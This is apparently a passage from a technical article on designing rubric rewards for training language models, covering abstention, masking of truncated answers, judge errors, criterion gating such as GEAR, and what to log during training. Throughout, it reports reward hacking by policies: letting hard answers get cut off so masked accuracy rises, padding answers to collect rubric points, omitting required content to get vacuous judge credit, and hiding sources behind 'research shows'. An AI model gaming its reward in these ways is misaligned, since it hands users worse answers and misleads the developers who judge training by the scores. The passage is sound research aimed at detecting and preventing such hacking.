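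In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried five settings of the fixed value on each of three sets of factual questions, training a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for each combination.

| Reward for declining | Answering should pay above |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0% |
| −0.9 | 5% |
| −0.75 | 12.5% |
| −0.5 | 25% |
| 0 | 50% |

The policies didn't follow these thresholds, which would have made the share of questions answered fall step by step. They answered nearly every question at −1 and far fewer at −0.9. Further increases made little difference, and the share didn't always move in the expected direction.

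GRPO's reward normalization probably explains part of this jump. Suppose four of five responses are wrong and earn −1 each, while the fifth declines. Declining has an advantage of +1.79 whether it earns −0.9 or 0, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference. On questions that the model never gets right, any reward above −1 for declining therefore has the same effect. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) argues that declining can also remove the gradients that would otherwise correct the policy, including the pull toward the original model.

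In these experiments, declining gave the whole response a fixed score, whereas a fill fixes only one criterion's part of the score. But in both cases the policy can choose whether to take the fixed value. The results suggest that a developer can predict from the formula which way a policy will move, but not how far. A slightly higher fill could have the same effect as a much higher one, especially where responses tie on everything else.

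### Answers cut off at the length limit

The best evidence on masking comes from answers cut off by a length limit. Models that reason at length can produce up to a maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words), and an answer cut off at that limit has no final result to check. This counts as "cannot assess", because the finished answer would have been right or wrong, but the policy can influence how often answers are cut off.

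*DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, masks these answers because penalizing them can punish sound reasoning just for its length. Masking them raised its score on the AIME mathematics competition from 30 to 36. The system also has a softer alternative, a penalty that grows from 0 to −1 over the last 4,096 tokens before the limit. Adding it in a later step raised the score from 38 to 41.

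The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares three ways of treating answers cut off at a limit of about 8,000 tokens while training a 7-billion-parameter model. The first gave these answers a reward of 0. The second counted them as 0 in the group's average but skipped them in the update. The third masked them from both the average and the update. With this last mask, the share of cut-off answers rose steadily, and accuracy fell over all answers even though it improved among finished ones. The report calls this "a form of reward hacking".

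A small group shows why. Suppose one answer is correct, one is wrong and two are cut off. These are the differences from the group's mean, before dividing by the standard deviation:

| Treatment of cut-off answers | Correct | Wrong | Each cut-off answer | Sum over finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score as 0 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.50 |
| Count in the mean, skip in the update | +0.75 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.50 |
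| Leave out of both | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Overall, the first two treatments reinforce finishing an answer. Leaving cut-off answers out of both steps removes that effect, because finished answers are then compared only with each other. In the Skywork experiment, the second treatment gave results between those of the other two.

The report also writes average accuracy on a prompt as the share of answers that finish multiplied by the accuracy of those answers, since cut-off answers earn nothing. Full masking trains only the second factor. For example, a policy that finishes 60% of its answers and gets half of those right has an overall accuracy of 30%. If it lets its answers to the hardest problems get cut off, it might finish 40% and get 65% of those right. The masked score then rises from 50% to 65%, while overall accuracy falls from 30% to 26%.

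Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, found the same pattern with a different algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward, and uses that prediction as the baseline instead of comparing responses within a group. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on coding problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens. When they left cut-off answers out of the updates to both the policy and the critic, the share of cut-off answers approached 100%, even as the reward of finished answers improved. They also proved that, with an accurate critic, this kind of filtering maximizes the reward conditional on the answer finishing, an objective that doesn't encourage the policy to finish.

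Keeping cut-off answers in the critic's training lowers the baseline, so finished answers look better by comparison. In the experiment, this gave higher rewards and fewer cut-off answers, though both still worsened suddenly around step 160. The equivalent for a rubric is to let a masked criterion lower the baseline even if it adds nothing to the response's own update.

Other researchers have reported mixed results. *UloRL* (2025) found that masking made outputs grow rapidly, and went back to scoring cut-off answers as 0. In *VL Norm* (2025), masking produced the longest responses of the methods compared, probably because cut-off answers carried no penalty. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that masking had a clear benefit with a limit of 8,000 tokens, a smaller one at 16,000 and almost none at 24,000. In *Part I* (2025), masking led to longer responses with a limit of 20,000 tokens but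 shorter ones with a limit of 8,000. So the incentive to escape doesn't always dominate, and masking can still help when many good answers are being cut off, because it removes false penalties.

The penalty had side effects too. In another Skywork run, about 40% of answers were cut off at first. Each of these scored 0, so the policy quickly learned to write shorter answers, and the accuracy of its finished answers dropped sharply over the first 100 steps before recovering slightly. The lasting harm seems to have been small. In the comparison of the three treatments, all the models were equally accurate when tested with a limit of 32,000 tokens, and the model trained with the penalty used tokens most efficiently.

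### Adding content to collect points

Marking an inapplicable criterion as a fail creates the opposite problem, because a policy can earn points by adding unneeded content. The closest evidence comes from rubrics made up mostly of criteria that require something to be present and give a score of 0 when it is missing.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions raised the share of presence-based criteria it met from 27.6% to 42.5%. The share of absence-based criteria it met, which cover errors and unwanted content, fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses became longer and made more factual claims, including more incorrect ones. Three strong judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. The training judge agreed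 with the strong judges on 92% of verdicts, so its mistakes can't fully explain these results.

*Eat Your Precision* reports almost the same split. Training with the usual rubric reward raised scores on presence-based criteria by 15.0 percentage points and lowered scores on absence-based ones by 3.2. Answers became nearly four times as long, and a judge preferred them to the original model's only 3.1% of the time. Adding two general criteria, one for necessity and one for correctness, raised the win rate to only 4.3%. Raising the weights of the absence-based criteria brought it to 8.5%.

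FORK, a reward that also measures precision (the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct), worked better. It takes the harmonic mean of precision and rubric coverage, so a high value on one cannot make up for a very low value on the other. One version won 68.0% of comparisons with the original model. Another met nearly as many presence-based criteria as the usual reward did, and scored 2.5 points higher than the original model on absence-based ones.

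Precision is a form of masking with rescaling, since claims the response doesn't make drop out of the calculation. Used alone, it should therefore reward easy claims, and two studies suggest it does. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) trained a model to maximize the share of its claims that were supported. Precision rose by 24.7 percentage points, but the model won only 43.5% of comparisons, and some of its facts were less relevant to the question. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examined a reward based on the numbers of supported and total claims, with a relevance term that contributed little. The reward rose with the number of true statements that didn't address the prompt.

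These experiments don't cover policies that add content just to trigger an inapplicable criterion. The presence-based criteria came from rubrics written for each prompt, so most of them probably applied. The experiments do show that a policy will add material for points when additions carry little penalty, and the fail mark puts little penalty on an unneeded citation.

A weighted sum makes this worse, because points from easy criteria can make up for points missed on important ones. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics raised rubric coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but the model's score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as stating an emergency referral clearly, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Another version of the reward grouped the criteria, gave credit for a group only if the response met all of it, and added a condition that voids the group's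 credit. With this version, coverage reached 35.0 and the score on the physicians' criteria was 36.8. Both were higher than with the usual reward, but the score on the physicians' criteria was still well below the untrained model's.

### Credit without the content

A judge may give credit for missing content, which Fan and Yoon call "vacuous credit". A policy can then gain by omitting the content, without making the criterion inapplicable. The earlier formula still describes the incentive, with *v* as the average score the judge gives when the content is missing. If the judge credits 70% of omissions and the policy would meet the criterion in 60% of attempts, the policy gets a higher average score by omitting the content.

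Fan and Yoon looked for the effect by training Qwen3-8B on medical conversations, with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.4-mini as the judge. They had three stronger models score the results on separate prompts. With both judges, the training reward rose while the stronger models' scores fell. Vacuous credit persisted throughout training. Each setup had only one run, and the finding doesn't prove that vacuous credit caused the whole decline.

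As a control, the researchers deleted only generic statements from responses, and the two judges still gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases. When the researchers deleted required content, the rates were 82.0% and 69.8%. The judges gave credit less often when required content was missing, but still far too often.

As a remedy, Fan and Yoon have the judge give three scores for each criterion: whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it. The lowest of the three becomes the criterion's score. Removing the evidence checks from their full method lowered results by 1.22 points on one medical benchmark and 2.59 on another. A rubric with a "not applicable" option needs a similar safeguard, since a judge that overlooks missing content could also wrongly mark the criterion "not applicable". Both errors reward omission, but only the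 second affects the "not applicable" rate.

### Doctors who could exclude patients

People have faced a similar incentive. In 2004, the UK began paying family doctors partly according to its Quality and Outcomes Framework, which measured the percentage of eligible patients who received a given treatment or reached a health target. Doctors could use exception reporting to exclude patients who refused treatment or for whom a target was unsuitable. An excluded patient left the denominator, as an inapplicable criterion does under masking with rescaling, so excluding a patient who had missed the target raised the score.

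*Exclusion of Patients from Pay-for-Performance Targets by English Physicians* (Doran et al., 2008) examined records from 8,105 practices and found little evidence of widespread gaming. The median practice excluded 5.3% of patients. Exclusions were more common for treatments and health outcomes than for routine checks. Doctors may have been avoiding harder targets, but they may also have been making honest medical judgments, because a patient is more likely to have a good reason to avoid a drug than a blood-pressure check. Figures for whole practices can't show whether a particular exclusion was justified. *Doctor Behaviour under a Pay for Performance Contract* (Gravelle, Sutton and Ma, 2010) did find signs of gaming among Scottish practices.

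The English result is reassuring about people who have professional duties and must record a reason for each exclusion, but a policy has no such duties, and training strengthens any behavior that raises the reward. A low exclusion rate and a plausible pattern of exclusions are therefore weak evidence by themselves, and someone has to look at individual cases.

### What to log during training

A developer can test the incentive before training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Paraphrasing the answer moved the reward by about one point, a rough measure of the noise. To test citations the same way, a developer could delete every reference from some answers,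 add an unnecessary one to others, and replace named studies with "research shows". If deleting references that the user asked for raises the reward, the encoding or the judge needs fixing before training starts.

The basic figure to track during training is each criterion's "not applicable" rate on a fixed set of prompts, which should be split by whether the prompt calls for the content that the criterion evaluates. For example, the citation criterion always applies when users ask for sources, so any "not applicable" judgment on those prompts is an error. On other prompts, a rising rate may be harmless or even welcome.

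The "not applicable" rate should appear next to the score for the remaining responses. Suppose the rate for citations rises from 20% to 70%, while accuracy among answers with citations rises from 30% to 60%. The share of all answers with accurate citations has fallen from 24% to 18%, even though the accuracy score has doubled. The Skywork researchers could see the problem with masking because they plotted overall accuracy, accuracy among finished answers and the share of answers cut off. It also helps to count the groups in which every response is marked "not applicable" on a criterion, since the policy can't learn anything about that criterion from them.

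To see whether training is reinforcing answers that make a criterion inapplicable, a developer can compare advantages within each group. For example, a group might contain eight answers that each meet three of the four criteria other than citation accuracy. Four of the answers have no citations, one has an accurate citation, and three have invented ones.

| Treatment | Mean advantage without citations | Mean advantage with citations |
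|---|---|---|
| Masking with rescaling | +0.59 | −0.59 |
| Fail mark | −0.35 | +0.35 |

Training on the same eight answers moves the policy away from citing under rescaling and toward citing under the fail mark. All eight answers tie on the shared criteria, so the whole gap comes from the encoding and the citation verdicts. In other cases, a gap can also arise because answers without citations do better on the shared criteria.

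A gap of this kind can be legitimate, because training should discourage invented studies, so some responses need an audit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* shows a good way to do this. Every 25 training steps, it measured what share of the criteria newly credited by the training judge were rejected by all three stronger judges. With a weak training judge on medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65%, while with a strong one it stayed between 15% and 21%. Counting only new credit separates what the policy is learning from what it already did.

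The same calculation works for criteria that a policy newly escapes. Let *N* be 1 if a criterion applied to the response at the last checkpoint and the judge now marks it "not applicable", and let *J* be 1 if reviewers decide that it should still apply. The share of new escapes that are wrong is

$$\frac{\sum w N J}{\sum w N}$$

where *w* is the criterion's weight and the sums run over all prompts and criteria in the fixed set. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a related check every 20 steps, measuring how often the training judge credits a criterion that a stronger judge from another model family rejects. A developer could likewise count how often the training judge says "not applicable" and the stronger judge doesn't. People should still read at least some of the cases.

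Reviewers should see the prompt with the old and new responses side by side. An answer that used to cite an invented study has improved if it now gives just the dose, but not if it makes the same claim and attributes it to "research", even if the judge correctly found no citation to check. If many of the responses that newly avoid the criterion use such vague attributions, the criterion's condition is too narrow and should also cover claims that need a source. If "not applicable" is scored as a fail, reviewers should instead look at newly triggered criteria and check whether the added citations help anyone who asked the question.

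## Writing applicability into the rubric

Developers can settle many applicability questions before a judge sees any response. They can write criteria specific to one prompt, reword a conditional criterion so it always has an answer, or link two criteria so one counts only if the other holds.

### Criteria written for one prompt

Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, based on a reference answer. A rubric for a question about sodium bicarbonate can then include a criterion for the correct dose and none for citations.

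The main difficulty is that writing the criteria takes expert knowledge. Clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, or nearly ten per conversation. To see whether a model could do this work, Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,500 of the benchmark's prompts and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
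|---|---|
| Rubrics written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubrics written by a model that saw reference answers | 35.9% |
| Rubrics written by a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| No rubric; the judge compares the response with a reference answer | 31.7% |

A model can write the criteria about as well as experts can, but it needs good reference answers to do so. Rubrics written without them were barely better than comparing each response with a reference answer and using no rubric.

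The generic list that did worse in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments is weak evidence about inapplicable criteria, because its four criteria (correct, complete, concise and helpful) apply to almost any question. The researchers attribute its poor results to its omission of prompt-specific requirements and common mistakes.

Criteria written for one prompt can still be conditional. The sodium bicarbonate rubric has an item that deducts a point for not mentioning the risks of rapid overcorrection "if only the full calculated bicarbonate amount is administered". A judge could read those words as a description of the risk, so that the item applies to every answer, or as a condition, so that it applies only to answers that recommend the full dose. Under the second reading, the rubric's author can't know in advance which responses the item will apply to.

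### Choosing rules by the type of reply

It takes less work to sort prompts into a few types and keep one set of rules for each. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI used this approach for safety training. The paper distinguishes three types of reply: a hard refusal, which is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help; a soft refusal, such as an empathetic reply to someone considering self-harm; and full compliance. The content of the request determines which type is wanted, and the type determines which rules apply.

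In OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, a grader model estimates the probability that each of a list of simple statements, such as "contains a short apology", is true of the response. The reward uses 20 features for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for compliance. Some features are these probabilities. Others combine them into classes such as "ideal" by multiplying the relevant probabilities and normalizing across the classes. The total reward is a weighted sum of the features plus the score from an ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness. The best hard refusal apologizes, isn't judgmental and doesn't comply. The rules require the model to comply with harmless requests.

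In a human evaluation, the resulting model avoided unsafe content in 97.3% of cases and unnecessary refusals in 97.0%. A model trained on human safety ratings scored 100% and 84.7%. These results are for the whole method, so they don't show how much the separate rule sets contributed.

The drawback is that some prompts get the wrong rules. Human labels agreed with the automatic ones for 85% of the prompts marked for compliance, 90% for hard refusal and 96% for soft refusal. Such an error does more damage than one wrong "not applicable" verdict because it affects every response to the prompt. For example, the rules for hard refusals favor refusing over helping, even when the request is harmless. Subtracting the group's mean doesn't fix this, because the wrong rules change the ranking of the responses.

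Some requests also don't fit any one type. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that a strict boundary between refusing and complying is brittle when the user's intent is unclear. A biology question, for example, may be safe to answer in general terms but dangerous to answer in detail. They instead propose safety training that focuses on the output, which means examining the response as well as the prompt.

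### Rewording a conditional criterion

The citation criterion could be reworded as "Every source cited is accurate, and the response gives sources where the user asked for them." This wording covers answers without citations, so the judge no longer needs a "not applicable" option. The table compares the single criterion with the two-question form described earlier.

| Request and answer | Two-question form | Reworded criterion |
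|---|---|---|
| Asked only for the dose; no citations | Not applicable | Met |
| Asked only for the dose; cites a study that does not exist | Not met | Not met |
| Asked for sources; no citations | Not met | Not met |
| Asked for sources; one citation correct, one with the wrong year | Partly met | Not met |
| Asked for sources; cites a guideline the judge cannot open | Cannot assess | Cannot assess |

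The first row shows that rewording the criterion has the same effect as giving full marks when it doesn't apply. The developer may want this, but the stored verdict is now just "met", so nobody can track how often the policy avoids the criterion.

The new sentence also combines two requirements, so "not met" could mean that the sources are missing or that they are wrong. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) list such combined criteria among nine ways a rubric can fail. They deliberately damaged 60 expert-written rubrics, sometimes by merging criteria, and measured the effect on 17 indicators of quality. Merging criteria raised the rubrics' score on one indicator, the average relevance of a criterion to the task's goals, with a large effect size of 1.50. A developer who checks reworded rubrics by their relevance could therefore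 mistake a merged criterion for an improvement.

Splitting the criterion into "Gives sources if the user asked for them" and "Contains no inaccurate citations" makes the verdicts clearer, but an answer that needed no citations then meets two criteria by default instead of one.

### Letting one criterion depend on another

A developer can also keep the criteria separate and add a gate that lets one criterion count only if another holds. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed a method called GEAR for this purpose in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*. They call it false credit propagation when a criterion adds a reward or penalty even though the condition that justifies it is absent. This can happen even when the judge scores every criterion correctly, because the error comes from adding up the scores as if the criteria were independent.

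Before training, a language model reads the prompt and its rubric, but no responses, and links "parent" criteria to the "child" criteria that depend on them. Each link has a retention factor, the share of the child's score that remains if the parent fails. The examples come from that model's instructions.

| Link | Parent | Child | Retention factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak prerequisite | Suggests a muscle strain | Adds that warm compresses may help | 0.6 |
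| Strong prerequisite | Explains that the potassium level is normal | Concludes that low potassium is an unlikely cause | 0.2 |
| Activation | Mentions that the patient is pregnant | Recommends a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy (a penalty) | 0 |

The judge gives each criterion *i* a score *p<sub>i</sub>* between 0 and 1, which GEAR treats as the probability that the criterion holds. GEAR starts with the criteria that have no parents, whose scores stay the same, and then works down the links:

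$$\hat{q}_i = p_i \prod_{j \in \text{Pa}(i)} \big(\hat{q}_j + (1-\hat{q}_j)\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

Here Pa(*i*) is the set of the child's parents, *q̂<sub>j</sub>* is a parent's adjusted probability and *λ<sub>ji</sub>* is the retention factor of the link. If a child scores 0.9 and its activating parent has a probability of 0.1, the child's adjusted score is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0) = 0.09. The adjusted score would be 0.25 if the parent were a strong prerequisite instead, and 0.58 if it were a weak one.

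The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores divided by the total positive weight:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i w_i \hat{q}_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

The calculation takes about four milliseconds per response once the judge has finished. The accuracy of the links is a bigger concern. Two people checked 180 links and found that 91.7% were valid. Of the valid links, 87.3% had the right type, so about 80% of the links checked were both valid and correctly typed. They didn't look for missing links.

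The links also confirm that criteria in prompt-specific rubrics often depend on one another. About 92% of the HealthBench rubrics had at least one link, and the average rubric had 11 links among 11 or 12 criteria, although these counts include prerequisite links as well as activation links.

In the pregnancy example, the parent criterion's score depends on whether the response mentions the pregnancy. If a response overlooks the pregnancy and recommends the unsafe drug, the parent scores close to 0 and switches off the penalty. The penalty should instead depend on whether the patient is pregnant, which the prompt already establishes.

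### Why hard gates did worse than no gate

Lv and colleagues compared GEAR with a flat sum, which ignores the links, and with a hard gate, which uses the same links but treats each as all or nothing. They trained two models with GRPO and averaged three runs for each method.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B on HealthBench-500 | Llama-3.1-8B on HealthBench-500 | Leakage | Child's score kept when the parent holds |
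|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat sum | 56.7 | 54.1 | 0.0922 | 100% |
| Hard gate | 54.6 | 53.0 | 0 | 18.8% |
| GEAR | 62.9 | 62.5 | 0.0032 | 27.1% |

Leakage is the share of the rubric's positive weight that a child still contributes when it scores at least 0.5 but its parent scores less. GEAR reduced leakage by 96.5%. Prerequisites can't account for most of this reduction, because a child whose only parent is a prerequisite keeps at least 20% of its score. So most of the leakage must have come from activation links or from children with several parents.

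GEAR also did better than the flat sum on a writing benchmark and a legal one, and the hard gate again did worse than either method. The gain depends on correct links. With randomly rearranged links, Qwen2.5-7B scored 55.8 on HealthBench-500, slightly below the flat sum but above the hard gate with the correct links.

Lv and colleagues suggest that the hard gate discards valid partial credit when the judge's scores are noisy. Suppose a child scores 0.9 and the cut-off for its parent is 0.5. If the parent's score falls from 0.55 to 0.45, a hard gate reduces the child's score from 0.9 to 0, while GEAR's activation link lowers it only from 0.50 to 0.41. A hard gate also treats a weak prerequisite as an absolute requirement.

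Another of their experiments helps separate these explanations. They raised every retention factor to the fourth power, leaving 0.13 for weak prerequisites and 0.002 for strong ones, which is almost as strict as the hard gate but has no cut-off. Qwen2.5-7B's average over the three benchmarks fell from 72.6 with the usual factors to 68.0, compared with 64.0 for the hard gate and 66.4 for the flat sum. Excessive strictness therefore seems to explain about half the gap between GEAR and the hard gate, and the cut-off probably explains most of the rest.

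GEAR itself removes a lot of legitimate credit. Even when parent and child both scored at least 0.5, the child kept only 27.1% of its score on average. GEAR did better on human-labeled cases, keeping 64.8% compared with 23.1% for the hard gate. Some of the loss comes from chains of prerequisites. If three criteria each score 0.8 and strong prerequisites connect them in a row, their adjusted scores are 0.80, 0.67 and 0.59.

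*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that all-or-nothing scoring worked better. Giving credit only when a response met every criterion in a set, without changing the criteria's wording, raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9. One likely reason is that the judge gave one verdict on each set as a whole, so a mistake about one criterion didn't automatically cancel the others. Strictness itself may not have helped much, since the full method, which also rewrote the criteria, scored 36.3 with partial credit for each set and 36.8 with all-or-nothing credit. Strictness can also weaken the training signal by producing ties. When all the criteria formed one set, every response to a prompt got the same reward about two thirds of the time.

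Lv and colleagues also tried writing each parent's condition into the child criterion and using a flat sum. This raised the average score across both models and all three benchmarks from 66.5 to 70.2, while GEAR raised it to 73.3. Rewording the criteria achieved just over half of GEAR's gain, which may be enough for a developer who doesn't want to change the reward calculation.

### What a switched-off criterion costs

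GEAR reduces a child criterion's score but leaves its full weight in the divisor. Suppose a rubric has five criteria with weights of equal size. Four always apply, and the response meets three of them. The fifth depends on a condition that has no weight of its own.

| Fifth criterion | Condition holds, statement true | Condition holds, statement false | Condition does not hold |
|---|---|---|---|
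| "The citations are accurate" (+1) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| "A citation is invented" (−1) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Under the ZERO setting in Rao and Callison-Burch's framework, switching off a positive criterion lowers the score as much as failing it, while switching off a penalty doesn't lower the score. This makes sense for a prerequisite, because a response that gets the basic facts wrong should still lose the points for conclusions that depend on them. It makes less sense for an activation link, where the child criterion may not apply at all.

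#### A version that rescales

The formula can be changed so that activation links also reduce the divisor. Let *g<sub>i</sub>* be the product of the adjusted probabilities of criterion *i*'s activating parents, or 1 if it has none. Because the retention factor for activation is 0, *q̂<sub>i</sub>* already contains this product. Applying it to the divisor as well gives

$$r = \frac{\sum_i w_i \hat{q}_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i g_i}$$

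Prerequisites don't affect the divisor, so failing one still lowers the reward. In the example, the response that the citation criterion doesn't apply to now scores 3/4, or 0.75, instead of 0.60. If the condition has a probability of 0.1 and the citation criterion scores 0.9, the reward is 3.09/4.1, or about 0.75, compared with 0.62 under GEAR. This version is an untested derivation, so its effect on training is unknown.

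Like ordinary rescaling, the soft gate would reward the policy for avoiding criteria on which it scores below its own average. Because the gate is soft, the policy would also gain by lowering the judge's probability that such a criterion applies. Suppose the policy averages 0.75 on four other equally weighted criteria and would score 0.3 on the citation criterion. The reward is 0.66 if the judge's probability that the citation criterion applies is 1, 0.70 if it is 0.5, and 0.75 if it is 0. The policy could benefit from phrases like "research shows", which leave it unclear whether the response is citing anything.

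GEAR's original formula and the fail mark both create the opposite incentive for positive criteria, because the policy gains by triggering the condition even if it then does poorly. Neither incentive arises if the condition concerns only the user's request, because the policy can't change the request.

### Gates based on quality

A gate can also enforce a minimum standard, which is a different purpose from deciding applicability. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to answer questions about images, using rubrics that label each criterion "essential" or "additional". The reward is a weighted sum of the scores, but it becomes 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5 or if two or more essential criteria score below 1. This prevents a response from making up for a serious failure with minor successes.

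A gate like this makes errors about applicability much more serious. If the citation criterion is essential, an answer that needed no citations but gets the fail mark loses its whole reward instead of a fifth. The gate would pass an answer with one midpoint fill but not an answer with two. A developer who masks an inapplicable criterion therefore has to leave it out of the gate as well as the sum.

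In three comparisons, each with different training data, Yu and colleagues' method scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on average across 15 benchmarks than training with ordinary verifiable rewards. The method also changed how the criteria were scored, so these results don't isolate the effect of the gate.

More reliable verdicts may be one reason this hard gate did no obvious harm. Yu and colleagues trained their judge specifically for scoring, which raised its accuracy on individual criteria from 71.7% to 95.0%. In the data they used to train and test it, a program made the final check on about 61% of the criteria. If a rubric has three essential criteria and the judge's errors are independent, all three verdicts are right 86% of the time at the higher accuracy, but only 37% at the lower.
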